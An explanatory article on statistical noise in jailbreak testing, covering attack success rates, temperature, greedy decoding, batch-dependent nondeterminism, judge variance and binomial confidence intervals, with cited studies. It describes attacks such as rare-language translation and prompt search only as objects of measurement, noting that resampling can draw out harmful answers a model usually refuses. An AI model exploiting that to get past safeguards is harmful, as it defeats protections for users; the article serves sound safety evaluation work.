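# Sampling variance in jailbreak evaluation

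## What does a jailbreak test measure, and where does chance enter?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Companies and academic groups test jailbreaks to find weak spots and to check whether a new defence has fixed them. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), and they rank attacks by it. But a language model normally picks its words partly at random. It can refuse a prompt on one try and answer the same prompt fully on the next, so part of a published ASR may be due to chance.

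### One test from start to finish

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small models that anyone can download. Their test set held 50 requests, meaning harmful questions or tasks that a model should refuse. One asked for a letter of false accusations to send to somebody's employer. An attack is a method that turns such requests into attack prompts, the exact texts sent to the model. One of the eight translates the request into a language that is rare in training data.

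The model generates a response to the attack prompt, and a judge decides whether that response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, another language model, or a much cruder method such as keyword matching, which counts every response as a success unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. When asked for the letter, one model only translated the request back into clumsy English. Keyword matching counts that response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though the model never wrote the letter. The verdict is a proxy for what the tester wants to know, which is whether the model did the harmful thing.

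The tester repeats this for all 50 requests, and the ASR is the share of requests that count as successes, so 20 successes give an ASR of 40%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when the denominator is the number of attack goals, which here means requests. A tester who collects several responses to one request needs a rule for combining them into one result, and different papers use different rules under the same name. Here, n is the number of requests and K is the number of responses per attack prompt, which is 1 in the simplest test.

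### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software randomly draws one using those probabilities. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, by Lin, Suri and colleagues, gives an example of a step where the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.06. The drawn token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, repeating this until the response ends. A different draw early on can therefore change the rest of the response.

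A few settings control the draw. Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so T = 1 changes nothing. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. (Its p is unrelated to the success probability p defined below.) With a total of 0.9, the first three tokens in the example stay, since their probabilities add up to 0.92, and the fourth can no longer occur. For two of their three models, Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the models, and a top-p of 0.9.

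The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the random seed is the number that starts it. With the same seed, model and software, the same prompt usually gives the same response.

Suppose that only two first tokens are possible after a certain attack prompt. One starts a refusal and has probability 0.7, and the other starts an answer and has probability 0.3. Suppose also that the rest of the response always continues the way it started. If we send the same prompt twice to the same model, with identical settings and fresh seeds, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one response is a refusal and the other is an answer.

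The probability of an answer also depends on the decoding settings. It is 0.3 at T = 1, about 0.16 at T = 0.5, about 0.40 at T = 2, and zero under greedy decoding. A tester who used greedy decoding would record a refusal every time, while users of the same model at T = 1 would get an answer three times in ten. This matters in practice because chatbots in ordinary use sample their words, while Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on weaknesses in safety testing, describe greedy decoding as the dominant choice in research on attacks.

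Turning the temperature down is a poor way to remove noise because it changes the quantity the test measures. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study of language-model tests in general, observes that averaging over responses and fixing the seed both leave the expected score unchanged, whereas the other usual remedies shift it. However, fixing the seed only makes one draw repeatable, and that draw may not be typical.

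Testers cannot change the temperature on some commercial models, so they have to accept the randomness and measure it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), calls that set temperature or top-p can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. Anthropic (2026) had announced in June that Claude Sonnet 5 would reject any value other than the default. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes a similar error message for GPT-5 mini, which accepted only a temperature of 1.

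### The success probability and a single verdict

In the invented case the attack prompt has a success probability of 0.3. In general the success probability, p, is the long-run share of responses to one attack prompt that count as successes while the settings stay fixed. As a formula,

p = Σ P(r) × J(r),

where the sum runs over all possible responses r, P(r) is the probability that the model generates r, and J(r) is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the judge itself is partly random, J(r) becomes the probability that it returns a 1. The sum is needed because real responses do not hang on their first token. A model can begin by complying and then "recover" into a safe answer, as Beyer and colleagues note, and the reverse can happen as well. The formula also makes plain that p belongs to a whole set-up (attack prompt, model, settings and judge) and would change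 if any of them did.

Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible responses. A tester sees a verdict on only one of them, and that verdict is either 0 or 1. If p = 0.3, then on average the verdict is 0 on seven tries out of ten, which makes the attack prompt look useless, and 1 on the other three, which makes it look like a reliable jailbreak. Prompts with p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 can produce the same verdict on any given try.

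The variance of the verdict, p(1−p), measures this scatter and equals 0.21 in the example. It is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero only when the model always refuses or always complies. Averaging the verdicts on K independent responses to the same prompt divides this within-prompt variance by K.

For a safety tester, wrongly judging a model safe is the more worrying error. A single output may miss rare but serious failures, according to *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), and Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about a single refusal. Intermediate values of p are also common enough to matter. When Larsen (2025) varied only temperature and seed in *The Instability of Safety*, 18 to 28% of harmful requests, depending on the model, led to more than one kind of verdict.

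### Chance outside the response

The judge can also add randomness. If it is a language model running above temperature zero, it may label the same response harmful once and harmless the next time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives an example with seven plainly harmful responses and three borderline ones, each of which has an even chance of either label. The measured success rate can then range from 70% to 100% for the same ten responses, with a one in eight chance of each extreme. Sampling more responses averages out this variation if the judge evaluates each one separately, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently biased in one direction.

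Hardware and software also cause subtler variation. Graphics processors round their arithmetic, and the rounding can differ slightly between two runs of the same calculation. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one ranks first, which is one reason greedy decoding does not always give the same response to the same prompt. As long as these effects vary from call to call, averaging over repeated responses evens them out, as it does other random variation.

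Fixed differences in set-up can also change the ASR, but not by chance. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model in several reasonable configurations, and the ASR fell from 77% to 71% when they stored the model's numbers in a coarser format. If a tester always uses the coarser format, collecting a thousand responses will only make the estimate for that format more precise.

Many attacks also involve chance before the test begins. Some fill in a fixed template, but others generate many candidate prompts, often using a second language model, and keep one that worked. Repeating this search from another seed may produce a different prompt with a different p. Monteuuis and colleagues ran each of their attacks from five seeds. The success rate varied between seeds by at most 20 percentage points in most configurations and by 50 points in the worst one. That configuration used only ten prompts,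 so one changed result moved the rate by ten points.

Collecting more responses to a prompt found by one search doesn't show what another search would find. The tester has to repeat the search to learn that. A search that stops at its first success will sometimes stop at a lucky one, so the response that got a prompt selected is poor evidence of how well the prompt works. Monteuuis and colleagues describe an attack prompt that passed its search and then succeeded in only five of ten attempts.

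The last source of chance is the choice of requests. Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, so p varies from one request to the next. This is the between-request variance, and a test set that happens to contain many easy requests will make the attack look stronger than it is. Wang illustrates the problem with ordinary question-answering. Two models face the same 100 true-or-false questions and always give the same answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and repeating the questions would not change these scores. But with another 100 questions of the same kind, either score could easily move by five, which is the standard deviation, so a lead of two means little.

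Jailbreak test sets are small. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 requests and calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of about 42 to 58%. They suggest that random sampling of the responses would widen it further. That seems to me an overcorrection for a test with one response per request, because the variation in the 0/1 scores already includes chance in both the responses and the choice of requests.

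### Three ways of counting, and what a comparison needs

Researchers use three rules to count successes when they collect several responses per request. The averaged success rate is the share of responses that succeed, averaged over requests, and it estimates the mean of p. Success within N attempts is the share of requests for which at least one of N responses succeeds, which suits cases where an attacker can keep trying. The all-k rule, which Monteuuis and colleagues favour, counts a request only if all k responses succeed, so only consistent success scores highly. These rules can give very different figures for the same behaviour. With p = 0.3 and five independent responses, the expected results are 30%, 83% and 0.2% respectively.

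Under the averaged rate, comparing individual attack prompts requires repeated responses to each prompt. When comparing attacks over many requests, the need for repetition also depends on the number of requests.

If two attack prompts for the same request have p = 0.5 and p = 0.3, and each gets a single response, the better prompt comes out ahead 35% of the time, the worse one comes out ahead 15% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. One response each is therefore too few to rank them. A comparison over a few hundred requests is more reliable, even when K is 1, because lucky and unlucky responses partly cancel. More responses per request still help, but they reduce only the within-prompt part of the noise. With unlimited responses to the same 50 requests, a tester would know exactly how the two attacks compare on those 50 but would still be uncertain how they compare on another 50.

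## How much do responses to the same prompt differ, and does temperature zero stop it?

Larsen's study directly measures how much responses to the same prompt vary. It appeared in December 2025, and a revision in October 2026 changed some of its numbers and advice. It tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered the same 876 harmful requests at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with five random seeds at each temperature. That makes 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer hedged with warnings, or full compliance.

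The 18 to 28% of requests that drew more than one label did so across all 20 settings, so this range mixes the effect of temperature with the effect of the seed. At a fixed temperature only the seed differs, and the share of requests with more than one label is lower:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.3% |
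| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.8% |

Responses change more at higher temperatures, though for Qwen 3 the number of changes stays about the same above a temperature of 0.3. The changes at temperature zero, in the first column, are surprising because greedy decoding should give the same response every time.

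These shares depend on how many times the tester tries each request. A request with a success probability of 0.05 has a 23% chance of showing both outcomes in five responses and a 64% chance in twenty. The last column would therefore exceed the others even if temperature had no effect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) raises the related objection that an operator can't use switching rates in general to predict how many failures to expect over a given number of queries; that prediction requires p.

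Using three labels also makes the variation look larger than it would in most jailbreak tests, which score yes or no. An average of 24.9% of requests changed label across the four models. That figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

### Which requests change their verdict?

A larger Llama model, which served as judge for this part of the study, gave Llama 3.1 8B's responses the same label in all 20 settings for 68% of requests. Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 responses that carry its most common label. A request counts as unstable if its index is below 0.8, and 14.3% of requests were unstable.

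The unstable requests are heavily concentrated in the copyright category. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. If the category figures use the same labels as the overall ones, copyright accounts for about 100 of the roughly 125 unstable requests. The model fully complied in 45.9% of responses to copyright requests and 5.9% of responses overall, so it almost never fully complied with the other 764 requests. The changes outside copyright would therefore be mostly between refusals and partial answers.

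Larsen suggests that the model is unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Whatever the reason, the headline range depends on the mix of requests. Responses to plain requests would probably change less often in a test set about weapons and self-harm than in one full of disputed cases.

The study also reports that requests with more compliance are less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and presents this as a sign that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. Much of that correlation follows from arithmetic. Most requests have a p close to zero, and p(1−p) grows as p rises towards 0.5, so a request with more compliance will almost always look less stable.

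A request that looks stable may still have a success probability p above zero. Nguyen and colleagues sent a model 50 requests with no attack, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature. They manually inspected the responses and found at least one success for about 42% of the requests, but they call this an informal observation because one author judged the responses.

### How many responses reproduce the majority verdict?

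To find out how far a tester can trust a small sample, Larsen drew a few of a request's responses at random, took their majority label, and checked it against the majority label of the full set. At a fixed temperature the full set is five responses. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B only:

| Temperature | One response drawn | Three drawn | All five drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
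| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 100% |

When Larsen pooled all 20 settings, one response matched the overall majority 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1% and ten matched 97.8%.

The first version of the paper recommended at least three responses per request at every temperature, and said this would give more than 97% agreement. For the same level of agreement, the revision recommends one response at temperature zero, three at 0.3, and all five at 0.7 or 1.0. Its discussion and conclusion still recommend at least three at every temperature, but now say this would give 95% agreement.

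The newer advice is better but still too optimistic for measuring an attack. The 100% in the last column is true by definition, because it compares the result from five responses with itself. The data show that three responses fall short of 97% at high temperatures, but not that five are enough.

The smaller samples benefit from the same overlap. Suppose a model complies with a request half the time. One response would match the majority of five fresh responses 50% of the time. If the tester instead picks that response from the five, it matches their majority 69% of the time, and the majority of three picked from the five matches 81% of the time. These rates are higher only because the picked responses count toward the majority they are compared with, not because they are more informative.

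A majority label is also much easier to estimate than p. If a request has p = 0.1, three responses give the correct majority label, refusal, 97% of the time, which meets the threshold. But the share of successes among those three responses is zero in 73% of samples and one third in most of the others, and it can never be 0.1. A tester who records only majority labels will also treat two attack prompts with p = 0.05 and p = 0.4 as equal, because refusal is the majority label for both, even though the second succeeds eight times as often.

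The averages in the table understate how much verdicts vary on the requests where repetition matters most. At temperature 1.0, Llama's verdict changed on 23.6% of requests, and its mean stability index was 0.926. Requests whose verdict never changed have an index of exactly 1, so the shortfall comes entirely from those that changed. On those requests, a single response's label differs from the majority label about 31% of the time.

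Finally, the prompts were harmful requests with no attack applied, drawn from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, according to the revised text. The four models refused between 79% and 93% of the time, so most values of p were near zero and most samples agreed. An attack is meant to raise p, and a moderately successful one moves many requests into the middle of the range, where p(1−p) is largest. Responses to attack prompts therefore probably agree less than those in this table, at least for attacks that work some of the time.

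### Why do greedy responses still differ?

The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, so five runs of the same request should give five identical texts. They did for 73.4% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Responses can differ at temperature zero partly because of rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits for each number, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so small rounding differences can occur all the time.

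The programs that do a model's arithmetic generally avoid operations whose result depends on timing, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on the same chip gives an identical result every time. He therefore rejects the common explanation that the order of addition changes between runs because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

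To save time, a server processes prompts that arrive together as one batch, and the size of that batch can change from one run to the next. The software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size, so the numbers for any one prompt depend slightly on how many other prompts are in the batch, which the sender can neither see nor control. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can tip a near-tie between two tokens, and the rest of the text may then change as well.

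He tested this on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters by asking it 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

He fixed the problem by rewriting the relevant programs so that they always add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out the same. The rewritten programs are slower. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Over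 50 trials, the normal mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs depending on the test, and the deterministic mode always produced one.

### How often does this change the verdict?

Differences in wording are far more common than differences in verdict. Qwen 2.5 gave at least two different texts under greedy decoding on 82% of Larsen's requests, but the verdict changed on only 9.2%. One likely reason is that many refusals are clear from the first few words, while small numerical differences often take effect later in the text. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed verdicts arose because the judge labeled identical texts differently.

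In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy tests on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including tests with disguised harmful requests. Only 12 to 58% of the responses were identical on the second run, but just 1.0 to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. Larsen's figure of 5 to 12% is higher partly because Larsen counted a request if any of its five responses was labelled differently. If one of the five labels differs from the rest, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if two differ, 6 of the 10 do. Larsen's range is therefore equivalent to roughly 2 to 7% for a single rerun.

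*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) isolated the effect of batching by sending the same prompts in batches of different sizes at temperature zero. On three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of the safety verdicts changed. Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals that the automatic scorer missed. Correcting for these errors lowers the rate to about 0.16%, although that figure rests on one person's reading. In a wider test of 15 models, without the manual correction, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Larsen had no human check either, so some of the changes in Larsen's results may also be scoring errors.

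The best evidence that batching is the cause comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose score had changed before, on the same hardware, first with the standard software and then with the version unaffected by batch size. Verdicts changed in 22 cases with the standard software and in none with the other version.

All of these verdict counts come from fairly small open models, and there is less evidence for commercial ones. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 prompts ten times each, at temperature zero, to two Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, so a commercial model can vary a good deal even at temperature zero. But the prompts were harmless questions about subjects such as arithmetic and history, because attack prompts would have broken the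 provider's terms of service. The study therefore didn't measure how often a refusal turns into an answer.

### What does greedy decoding do to the success probability?

Even if the software fix worked everywhere and greedy decoding always gave the same response, the test result could still be just as noisy. Miller (2024) explains why in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, using the example of a true-or-false test in which the model answers with a single token.

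Suppose that at temperature 1 the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of a score then has two parts. The between-question variance is 1/12, which is the variance of a number spread evenly over that range. The within-question variance is the average of p(1−p), which comes to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Under greedy decoding the model always gives the likelier answer, so every p above 0.5 becomes 1 and every p below 0.5 becomes 0. Half the questions now score 1 and half score 0. The within-question variance has disappeared, but the between-question variance has tripled to 1/4. The variance per question is:

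- temperature 1, one response: 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4
- temperature 1, K responses: 1/12 + 1/(6K)
- greedy decoding, any number of responses: 1/4

With one response per question, greedy decoding is no more precise than sampling. It moves the noise from the responses to the choice of questions, so averaging repeated responses can't reduce it. Sampling four responses per question lowers the variance from 1/4 to 1/8. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error is then 3.5 percentage points, while greedy decoding stays at 5 points no matter how often the tester repeats it.

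In that example the expected score is 50% either way only because the probabilities are symmetrical. In Miller's second example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the true average is 2/3. But three quarters of the questions have a probability above 0.5, so the greedy score is 75%. The between-question variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

The same thing can happen in a jailbreak test, in either direction. If greedy decoding rounds each p as it does in Miller's test, an attack with p = 0.4 on every request has an ASR of zero and one with p = 0.6 on every request has an ASR of 100%, so a 20-point difference in use becomes a 100-point difference in the test.

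For real responses, which are longer than one token, greedy decoding doesn't reliably produce the more probable verdict. Suppose a response can open with "Sure" (probability 0.4), "Sorry" (0.3) or "I can't" (0.3), and the opening determines whether the model complies. The model refuses 60% of the time, but greedy decoding picks "Sure" and the evaluation records a success. Saying that greedy decoding rounds p to the nearer of 0 and 1 is therefore a simplification.

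### Does greedy decoding make models look safer?

Beyer and colleagues argue that greedy decoding leads to over-optimistic safety results, because a model that looks robust under it may still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time under normal sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes greedy decoding as the setting in which models often appear most robust.

Measurements of temperature's effect on compliance are less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of responses, although Larsen warns that this may be because its text becomes less coherent at that setting. Monteuuis and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 on models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that their attacks' success rate changed by as much as 18 percentage points, without steadily rising or falling. Some of that variation may be noise, since part of their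 work used very small sets of prompts.

These mixed results are roughly what we would expect from Miller's arithmetic. Rounding values of p down hides real successes, so the model looks safer than it is when most values are below 0.5. If most are above 0.5, rounding up makes the attack look stronger. Plain requests and weak attacks belong to the first group, so it is reasonable to worry about false reassurance there, but greedy decoding doesn't necessarily make a model look safer under a strong attack.

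The stronger objection to greedy decoding is that most users get sampled responses, so the p that matters to them is the one at the settings they use. This holds whether greedy decoding overestimates or underestimates p. Beyer and colleagues add that the mismatch also affects attackers, because a prompt that works under greedy decoding may not work reliably under normal sampling.

### What speaks for greedy decoding?

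The obvious argument for greedy decoding is that it costs less. It needs only one response per request, since more would add little, whereas a good estimate of p at temperature 1 requires paying to generate and judge many responses. For an attack that only fills in a template, ten responses cost about ten times as much as one.

A team with enough compute for an attack that searches for a prompt can usually test the resulting prompt more than once. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG, a well-known automated attack, runs the model 256,000 times to find a prompt for one request at its default settings. Generating a 500-token response takes about 500 runs, so nine extra responses would add 4,500 runs, or less than 2%, not counting the work of judging them.

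Greedy decoding also gives a nearly reproducible overall rate, because the verdicts that change do so in both directions and partly cancel. When Zhang and colleagues repeated nine greedy tests of 100 harmful requests each, the refusal rate never moved by more than two percentage points. If p varied evenly from 0 to 1 across requests and the tester sampled one response to each, sampling the responses would alone produce a standard deviation of about four points. Greedy decoding is therefore useful for checking whether a software change has altered a model's behaviour. Kadadekar's experiment relied on this, because without random draws any change in a verdict had to come from how the server ran the model or from the scoring.

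A tester who runs the model on their own machines should also be able to reproduce responses at temperature 1 by fixing the seed and using software whose results don't depend on batch size. Those responses would at least come from the distribution that users see, and the tester could add more seeds later to estimate p, which isn't possible with greedy decoding.

Some commercial models have a fixed temperature, so evaluators can't choose temperature zero. One of them, Claude Opus 5, also writes out its reasoning before it answers unless the caller turns this off, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, and by default the caller doesn't see that text. Random variation in the reasoning can also make two responses to the same attack prompt differ, and the only way to find out how often that happens is to collect repeated responses.

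## How many responses does one attack prompt need?

To estimate an attack prompt's success probability, a tester samples responses and counts the successes. The number of responses needed depends on how precise the estimate must be and how the tester will use it.

### The standard error of a success share

Suppose a tester sends an attack prompt K times and gets S successes. The estimate of p is the share S/K. Since averaging K independent verdicts divides their variance by K, the variance of this share is p(1−p)/K. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true p:

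SE = √(p(1−p)/K)

In percentage points, it comes to:

| True p | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 25 | K = 100 | K = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 21.8 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 45.8 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many responses. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 for ten responses and 0.05 for a hundred. Ten responses give only a rough estimate, because about one test in nine would show a success rate below 30% or above 70%.

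A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. Setting it equal to a chosen margin m and solving for K gives

K = 1.96² × p(1−p) / m²

At p = 0.5, a margin of 10 points takes about 96 responses, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384. These numbers are enough for any p because p(1−p) is largest at 0.5. At p = 0.1, the same margins take about 35 and 138 responses.

However, a 10-point margin is of little use when p is 0.1, because the interval then runs from 0 (the prompt never works) to 0.2 (it works one time in five). For small p, the error as a fraction of p matters more. Keeping the margin to half of p takes 138 responses at p = 0.1 and about 1,520 at p = 0.01.

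All of this assumes that p stays fixed and that the responses are independent. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumptions in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* before they extrapolate to large numbers of attempts. The responses aren't independent if the tester reuses random seeds, since a hundred responses from ten seeds may contain only ten different draws. And p doesn't stay fixed if the provider updates the model during the test.

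### Why the simple interval fails near 0 and 1

The tester doesn't know p, so the usual approach is to put the observed share into the formula and report the Wald interval, which is that share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After one success in ten, the interval runs from −8.6% to 28.6%, although a probability can't be negative. After no successes in ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 0%, although ten refusals don't prove that the prompt never works.

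If p is 0.1, ten responses contain no successes 35% of the time, and the interval then misses p. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains p in only 65% of such tests.

A larger K does not always make the simple confidence interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true value. For p = 0.005, the figure rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. This happens because one success in 591 trials gives an upper limit just above 0.005, while one success in 592 gives a limit just below it. About 15% of tests produce exactly one success, and at 592 trials the intervals from all of these tests miss the true value.

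*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the simple interval on simulated language-model evaluations. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this interval for large samples. With 100 datapoints, the 95% interval contained the true success rate, p, 92.5% of the time, averaged over values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1. At p = 0.05 the figure was 88%, and low values of p are common in safety tests.

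### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval fixes the problem by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate value of p, instead of once from the observed share. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed share. With z = 1.96, the limits are

(S + z²/2) / (K + z²) ± z√K / (K + z²) × √( (S/K)(1 − S/K) + z²/(4K) )

For one success in ten, the centre is 2.92/13.84, or 21.1%, and the half-width is 19.3 points. The interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%.

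The Clopper-Pearson interval is computed directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. Its lower limit is the p at which S or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the p at which S or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten, the lower limit solves 1 − (1−p)¹⁰ = 0.025 and the upper limit solves (1−p)¹⁰ + 10p(1−p)⁹ = 0.025, so the interval runs from 0.3% to 44.5%.

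| 95% interval | 0 successes in 10 | 1 success in 10 | Tests in which it contains p, if p = 0.1 and K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (Wald) | 0% to 0% | −8.6% to 28.6% | 65% |
| Wilson | 0% to 27.8% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 93% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 30.8% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 99% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is wider as a result. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson for samples of up to 40, or the very similar Jeffreys interval, which gives 1.1% to 38.1% for one success in ten. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson, or a Bayesian interval in which all values of p start out equally likely.

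The Wilson interval is less reliable when p is very small, which matters for rare jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues show that in large samples its coverage falls to about 84% when p is near 0.18/K, or about 0.0018 with 100 responses. At that rate, roughly one test in six produces a single success, and the interval then starts just above the true value. This error makes the prompt look slightly more dangerous than it is, so a safety tester can usually accept it. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for a tester who needs a strict guarantee.

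For ordinary purposes, avoiding the simple interval matters much more than choosing between the other two. With either of them, ten responses establish little, since p could still be 2% or 40% after one success.

### What does a run of refusals show?

If an attack prompt has success probability p, the chance of K failures in a row is (1−p)ᴷ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%, so

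upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. It would be the same mistake to conclude that an attack prompt never works because a model has refused it every time so far.

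| Refusals, with no success | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single refusal is consistent with almost any success rate. If none of K responses is a success, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/K when K is about 30 or more. For zero successes in ten, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson upper limits were a little higher than the one-sided bound of 26% because two-sided intervals allow only 2.5% for error at each end.

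Carter and Woolson also rearrange the formula to calculate how many responses a study needs. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a chosen limit, a tester needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − limit) responses, and the attack must fail in all of them. That means 29 responses for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With 100 responses per request, the number Nguyen and colleagues used, a prompt with p = 0.01 has a 63% chance of at least one success and a 37% chance of having none and looking perfectly safe.

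The 26% bound means that a prompt with p = 0.26 would still produce ten refusals in 5% of tests. It is not an estimate of p. The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time. If a tester tried 50 prompts with p = 0.26 ten times each, two or three would probably produce ten refusals, and it would be wrong to report those as safe.

### Telling two prompts apart on one request

Comparing two prompts takes more responses than measuring one, because the variances of the two estimates add. The sample size also depends on two probabilities the tester chooses. The significance level, commonly 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The power, commonly 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size.

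*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (2025) gives the standard formula for comparing two groups. For yes-or-no verdicts, with p₁ and p₂ as the two success probabilities, it becomes

responses per prompt = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

| Success probabilities | Responses per prompt, about |
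|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 94 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 430 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 1,560 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2,320 |

The number of responses needed depends mostly on the squared difference in the denominator, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 times as many responses as detecting a 20-point one. *Statistical primer* (2018), a guide for medical researchers, uses a slightly different approximation that gives 97 instead of 94 and 1,565 instead of 1,560, so these counts are only approximate.

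With only ten responses per prompt, a test comparing prompts with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 would detect the difference about 15% of the time. A non-significant result from such a small test is therefore no evidence that the two prompts are equally good.

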